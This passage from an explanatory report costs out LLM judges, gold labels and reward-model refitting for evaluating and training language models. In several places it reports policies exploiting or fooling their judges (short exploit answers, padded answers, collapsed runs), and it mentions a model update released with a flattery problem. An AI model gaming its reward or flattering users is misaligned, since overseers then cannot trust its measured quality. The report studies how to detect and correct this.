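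The price ratio also affects what share of answers to send to the expert. For the same judge, at 0.9 cents a call, the best share is about 6% if a gold label costs $5 and 18% if it costs $0.50. When the judge's price drops by 80%, the best share falls by a little over half, because the developer can afford to judge many more answers for each gold label.

### The compute bill for training

A small experiment can cost less than the figures in the table, because the developer can run an open-weight judge on the same hardware as the policy. Lyu and colleagues' runs averaged 4.8 hours on one processor, including the judge. At $4 per processor-hour, a run would cost about $19 for 76,800 graded answers. The whole study took about 242 processor-hours, which would cost less than $1,000 at the same rate.

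The runs lasted 2.7 hours when an exploit took over and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise, because the exploits were much shorter than real answers. A sudden drop in time per step can therefore warn of this kind of failure at no extra cost, but it wouldn't reveal the padded answers that rubrics encourage.

The largest runs by Liu and colleagues used 64 processors for about 120 hours, or 7,680 processor-hours. At $4 per processor-hour, that is about $31,000, half of it for running the judge. Each run graded at least 1.2 million answers.

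Fitting a judge that scored directly took an extra 80 to 160 processor-hours. A reasoning judge took 160 to 240 hours to train on the gold judge's reasoning, then 640 to 1,280 hours of reinforcement learning, which mostly taught it to produce scores in the right format. In total, the reasoning judge adds $3,200 to $6,100, although several training runs can share one judge.

Experts could not have graded all those answers. At $5 each, 76,800 labels would cost $384,000, and 1.2 million would cost over $6 million. Training on this scale therefore still needs a judge, though developers can use gold labels to correct it.

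### Ways to make the judge cheaper

One option is to replace most judge calls with ordinary programs. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs that score an answer on features such as coherence and relevance. They kept the programs that did best on 500 labelled pairs and combined their votes. Across five sets of preferences, the programs agreed with the reference labels 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The programs matched a 13-billion-parameter judge and ran 47 times faster.

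Writing the programs cost $7.21, while labelling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 cost about $364. That saving has mostly disappeared at current prices, since GPT-6 Luna could judge the same pairs for about $9. The programs are still faster, and their cost doesn't grow with the number of answers.

The programs also work as a filter. When Huang and colleagues let them decide clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 5.0 points higher than with that judge alone, and the system ran 2.9 times faster.

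The programs are less convincing as a training reward. A reward model trained on their labels scored 55.8% on RewardBench, and one trained on GPT-4's labels scored 52.2%, but neither is far above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding rich formatting to one of two equally good answers changed 23% of the programs' verdicts. A coding agent edited the programs to remove this bias and reduced that figure to 14%, but the formatted answer then won slightly more often than before. None of the main experiments trained a policy against the programs, and a policy could easily exploit a fixed bonus for, say, bullet points.

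Better prompting is another option. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested it on RewardBench 2, where a judge must score the best of four answers highest. They added one sentence to the prompt saying what mattered for that type of task, and averaged eight scores per answer. With a mid-priced model, this reached 85.8% accuracy, 13.5 points higher than a single call to a full-price model, at 1.3 times the cost. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three scores.

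Much of the gain from averaging probably comes from reducing ties, which the test counts as mistakes. For the full-price model, averaging raised accuracy by 9.8 points and cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5% of cases. Fewer ties would help in GRPO too, but averaging doesn't correct a judge's consistent biases.

Lail and Markham also tried sending answers to a larger model when the smaller one's scores varied widely. This was no better than averaging more scores, because the variation poorly predicted which verdicts were wrong.

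### What a better choice is worth

The cost-optimal formulas minimise the error in a reported score, but a developer choosing between models only cares about errors that would change the choice. Suppose a judge scores one model 15 points above another, and the judge's bias has never exceeded 5 points on similar models. Gold labels would improve the estimate but almost certainly wouldn't change the choice, so they aren't worth paying for in this decision.

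When the result is in doubt, gold labels are worth buying if:

- loss from a wrong choice × (error probability without the labels − error probability with them) > cost of the labels

Suppose that releasing the worse of two models would cost a company $500,000. With the judge alone, the company has a 20% chance of choosing the worse model. Buying 4,000 gold labels at $5 each would cut that chance to 5%. The labels would cost $20,000 and reduce the expected loss by $500,000 × 0.15 = $75,000, almost four times their cost.

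For a routine comparison between two prompts, a wrong choice might cost $20,000. The same labels would be worth $3,000 but still cost $20,000, so the developer should rely on the judge. Crowd labels at $0.50 each would cost only $2,000, so they would be worth buying if they were as accurate.

Gold labels may not be worth their cost even when the stakes are high. If the judge already chooses correctly 95% of the time and the labels would raise that to 97%, they are worth only $10,000 to the company with $500,000 at risk.

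The loss is usually a guess, so it can be easier to calculate the break-even loss first. In the main example, this is $20,000 divided by 0.15, or about $133,000. The developer then only needs to judge whether the loss is clearly above or below that figure.

### How many labels to buy

The drop from 20% to 5% is realistic for two models that are 2 points apart. A judge would choose the wrong model 20% of the time if its biases made the measured gap vary around the true gap with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If both models score around 70% and the developer labels 2,000 answers from each on separate prompts, combining those labels with the judge's scores reduces the chance of a wrong choice to 5%.

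Using the same prompts for both models achieves this with 1,000 labels in total, if exactly one model is right on 10% of prompts. The benefit is still $75,000, but the labels cost only $5,000. The table extends this calculation to other sample sizes. Its total is the expected loss from a wrong choice plus the cost of the labels at $5 each.

| Gold labels, both models | Chance of a wrong choice | Total if a mistake costs $500,000 | Total if a mistake costs $20,000 |
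|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $100,000 | $4,000 |
| 200 | 14.6% | $74,100 | $3,900 |
| 500 | 9.6% | $50,300 | $4,400 |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.5% | $17,500 | $10,300 |
| 4,000 | 0.2% | $20,800 | $20,000 |

For the important decision, the total cost is lowest at about 2,500 labels. The first 1,000 labels pay for themselves, but the next 1,000 are still worth buying because they save $17,500 and cost $5,000. For the routine decision, no number of labels is noticeably better than none.

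A developer doesn't know the true gap between models in advance, and picking the worse of two nearly equal models usually loses little quality. The developer can therefore also set the budget by putting a price on each point of quality. In the earlier example with ten candidates and three finalists, using 400 gold labels per finalist on shared prompts led to a choice about 0.5 points better than the judge's top scorer. Those 1,200 labels would cost $6,000, so they are worth buying if a point of quality is worth more than about $12,000.

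### The price of improving the judge itself

In training, the developer also buys gold labels to fit or refit the judge. Aouad and colleagues derived a ceiling that gives a rough idea of the returns, measured in units of σ, the standard deviation of quality among possible answers. The table shows the cost at $5 a label, assuming as before that 1% of answers are relevant to any one prompt.

| Increase in labels | Extra cost | Rise in the ceiling | Cost per σ |
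|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | $45,000 | 0.8σ | $57,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | $450,000 | 0.6σ | $700,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | $4.5 million | 0.6σ | $8.2 million |

Each tenfold increase makes a further improvement of one σ about 12 times as expensive. Crowd labels at $0.50 would cut every price by 90%, roughly the same saving as moving up one row in the table.

The formula also shows where to stop. With M labels and a ceiling of h × σ, one more label raises the ceiling by about σ/(M × h). If an improvement of one σ is worth V dollars, the last label pays for itself when:

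- total spending on labels ≈ V / h

The ceiling is between 2.5σ and 4.5σ for 1,000 to 1 million labels, so the best budget is about 22% to 40% of the value of one σ. If one σ is worth $164,000, the developer should stop at about 10,000 labels, which cost $50,000. Paying for 100,000 labels is justified only if one σ is worth about $2 million.

This assumes that actual quality rises as fast as the ceiling, but it may rise more slowly. A developer can check by fitting judges to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels and comparing the policies optimised against them. If quality rises half as fast as the ceiling, the best budget is about half as large.

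### Four spending plans

A developer who is deciding whether to train against a judge at all can compare four plans:

- **No optimisation.** The developer keeps the current model and uses the judge only to measure it.
- **A fixed judge with early stopping.** The policy trains for 400 steps against a small judge that scores directly. The developer buys 2,000 gold labels to decide when to stop and to check the result.
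- **A stronger judge.** The plan is the same, but a reasoning judge supplies the reward.
- **Repeated rounds.** The developer runs four rounds of 400 steps with the small judge, refits it on 2,500 fresh gold labels in each round, and buys the same 2,000 labels for checking.

The compute costs below are scaled from the runs by Liu and colleagues, at $4 per processor-hour. They exclude the small judge's computing costs. The stronger judge's cost includes about $6,000 to train it and $1,500 for a commercial model to label its 164,000 training examples.

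| Plan | Compute and AI labels | Gold labels | Total cost | Assumed gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Fixed judge, early stopping | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 0.6σ |
| Stronger judge | $18,000 | $10,000 | $28,000 | 0.8σ |
| Repeated rounds | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | 1.2σ |

The gains in the table are assumptions with some experimental support. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the best gain on HealthBench was a third larger with the stronger judge than with the weaker one, the same difference as in the table. The gain from repeated rounds is much less certain. An untested formula from Gao and colleagues predicts that four rounds would multiply the gain by about 2.4 in their example, but Wolf and colleagues found little improvement after three rounds.

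The next table gives the value of the gain minus the cost of the plan.

| Value of one σ | No optimisation | Fixed judge | Stronger judge | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | **$0** | −$3,000 | −$12,000 | −$56,000 |
| $50,000 | $0 | **$15,000** | $12,000 | −$20,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $45,000 | **$52,000** | $40,000 |
| $500,000 | $0 | $285,000 | $372,000 | **$520,000** |

Training becomes worthwhile when a gain of one σ is worth $25,000. The stronger judge becomes the best plan at $65,000, and repeated rounds at $130,000. The last threshold is sensitive to how much repeated rounds gain. If they gained 0.9σ instead of 1.2σ, it would rise to $520,000.

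A developer doesn't have to commit to four rounds at the start. Training once against a fixed judge is also the first round of the repeated plan, so the developer can run it, measure the gain with gold labels, and pay for another round only if the judge is now limiting further gains. The developer can use the fresh labels first to test the old judge and then to fit the new one.

### What changes the ranking

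**Exploitability.** Suppose the policy quickly learns to exploit the judge's flaws, halving the gains from either fixed judge, small or stronger. With one σ worth $100,000, the small judge now brings $15,000, the stronger judge $12,000, and repeated rounds of refitting still $40,000. Refitting becomes the best plan because its labels correct the flaws. Checking whether a judge is exploitable takes little compute by comparison. All the judge audits by Lyu and colleagues took about 12 hours on one small processor.

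A stronger judge may not replace fresh labels. The reasoning judges in the Meta and Yale study cost several times as much to train as the direct ones, but the policies still learned to fool them.

**Task difficulty.** Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited the judge only on hard prompts, so a fixed judge may be enough when the policy already solves most prompts. But training on easy prompts may not be worth much, because they leave less to gain.

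**Early stopping.** In the medical run with the weaker judge, training to the end lost about a fifth of the gain. A similar loss in the example above would be about 0.12σ. If one σ is worth $100,000, avoiding that loss is worth $12,000, slightly more than the $10,000 the checking labels cost. The checks are easier to justify as protection against a collapse like those in the Meta and Yale runs with direct judges.

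If five training runs share a judge fitted to $50,000 of labels, the labels cost $10,000 per run. Each run still needs some labels of its own, because different starting policies exploit different flaws in the judge.

Reuse also affects the choice between training and best-of-n. Choosing from 16 answers with a judge that costs 0.9 cents a call adds 14 cents to every prompt, not counting the cost of generating the extra answers. After about 215,000 prompts, the judge calls cost as much as one of the largest Meta and Yale training runs, or after 4.3 million prompts with the cheapest judge. Best-of-n is therefore attractive for a small or short-lived system, while a busy system benefits more from training.

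**The number of human labels per round.** *RLTHF* (2025) proposes a cheaper version of repeated labelling. A language model labels everything first. The distribution of a reward model's scores then helps identify the labels that are probably wrong, and people correct those before the next round. If this halved the 10,000 human labels needed for refitting without reducing the gain, repeated rounds would cost $55,000 and become the best plan when one σ is worth about $68,000, instead of $130,000. This method would still miss errors that the reward model shares with the labelling model.

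**Rule-based checks** can make the comparison unnecessary. The answer checker that supplied gold labels for Lyu and colleagues was nearly always right, and each extra check cost almost nothing. If such a program covers everything the developer cares about, training against it is better than paying for any judge. If it covers only part of the task, such as whether code runs but not whether it is readable, the developer can reserve gold labels for the rest.

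### Where the calculation breaks down

A calculation based on averages is poorly suited to rare but severe harms. If one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice, a random sample of 4,000 gold labels has only a 33% chance of including at least one such answer. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 labels and cost $150,000.

The expected loss is also too uncertain to guide a budget. If a disaster would cost $50 million, a probability of 0.1% justifies spending up to $50,000 to prevent it, and 1% justifies up to $500,000. A small sample can't distinguish between those probabilities. It makes more sense to set a release requirement and test the model against it with prompts written to provoke the harm. OpenAI had no such test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update.

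The rule for buying labels also assumes that more labels make a wrong choice less likely, which isn't true if the labels are biased. Suppose one model is really 2 points better than another, but the labellers like the worse model's style enough to give it a 3-point advantage. On average, the gold labels put the worse model 1 point ahead. The developer has a 67% chance of choosing the wrong model with 200 labels per model on shared prompts, and a 92% chance with 2,000.

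In that situation, spending the extra $18,000 would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A developer who doubts the labels should first spend some of the money on a different source, for instance by having better-qualified experts relabel 100 of the answers on which the two models differ. If these experts often reverse the original verdicts in favour of the same model, the developer needs to improve the labels before buying more.
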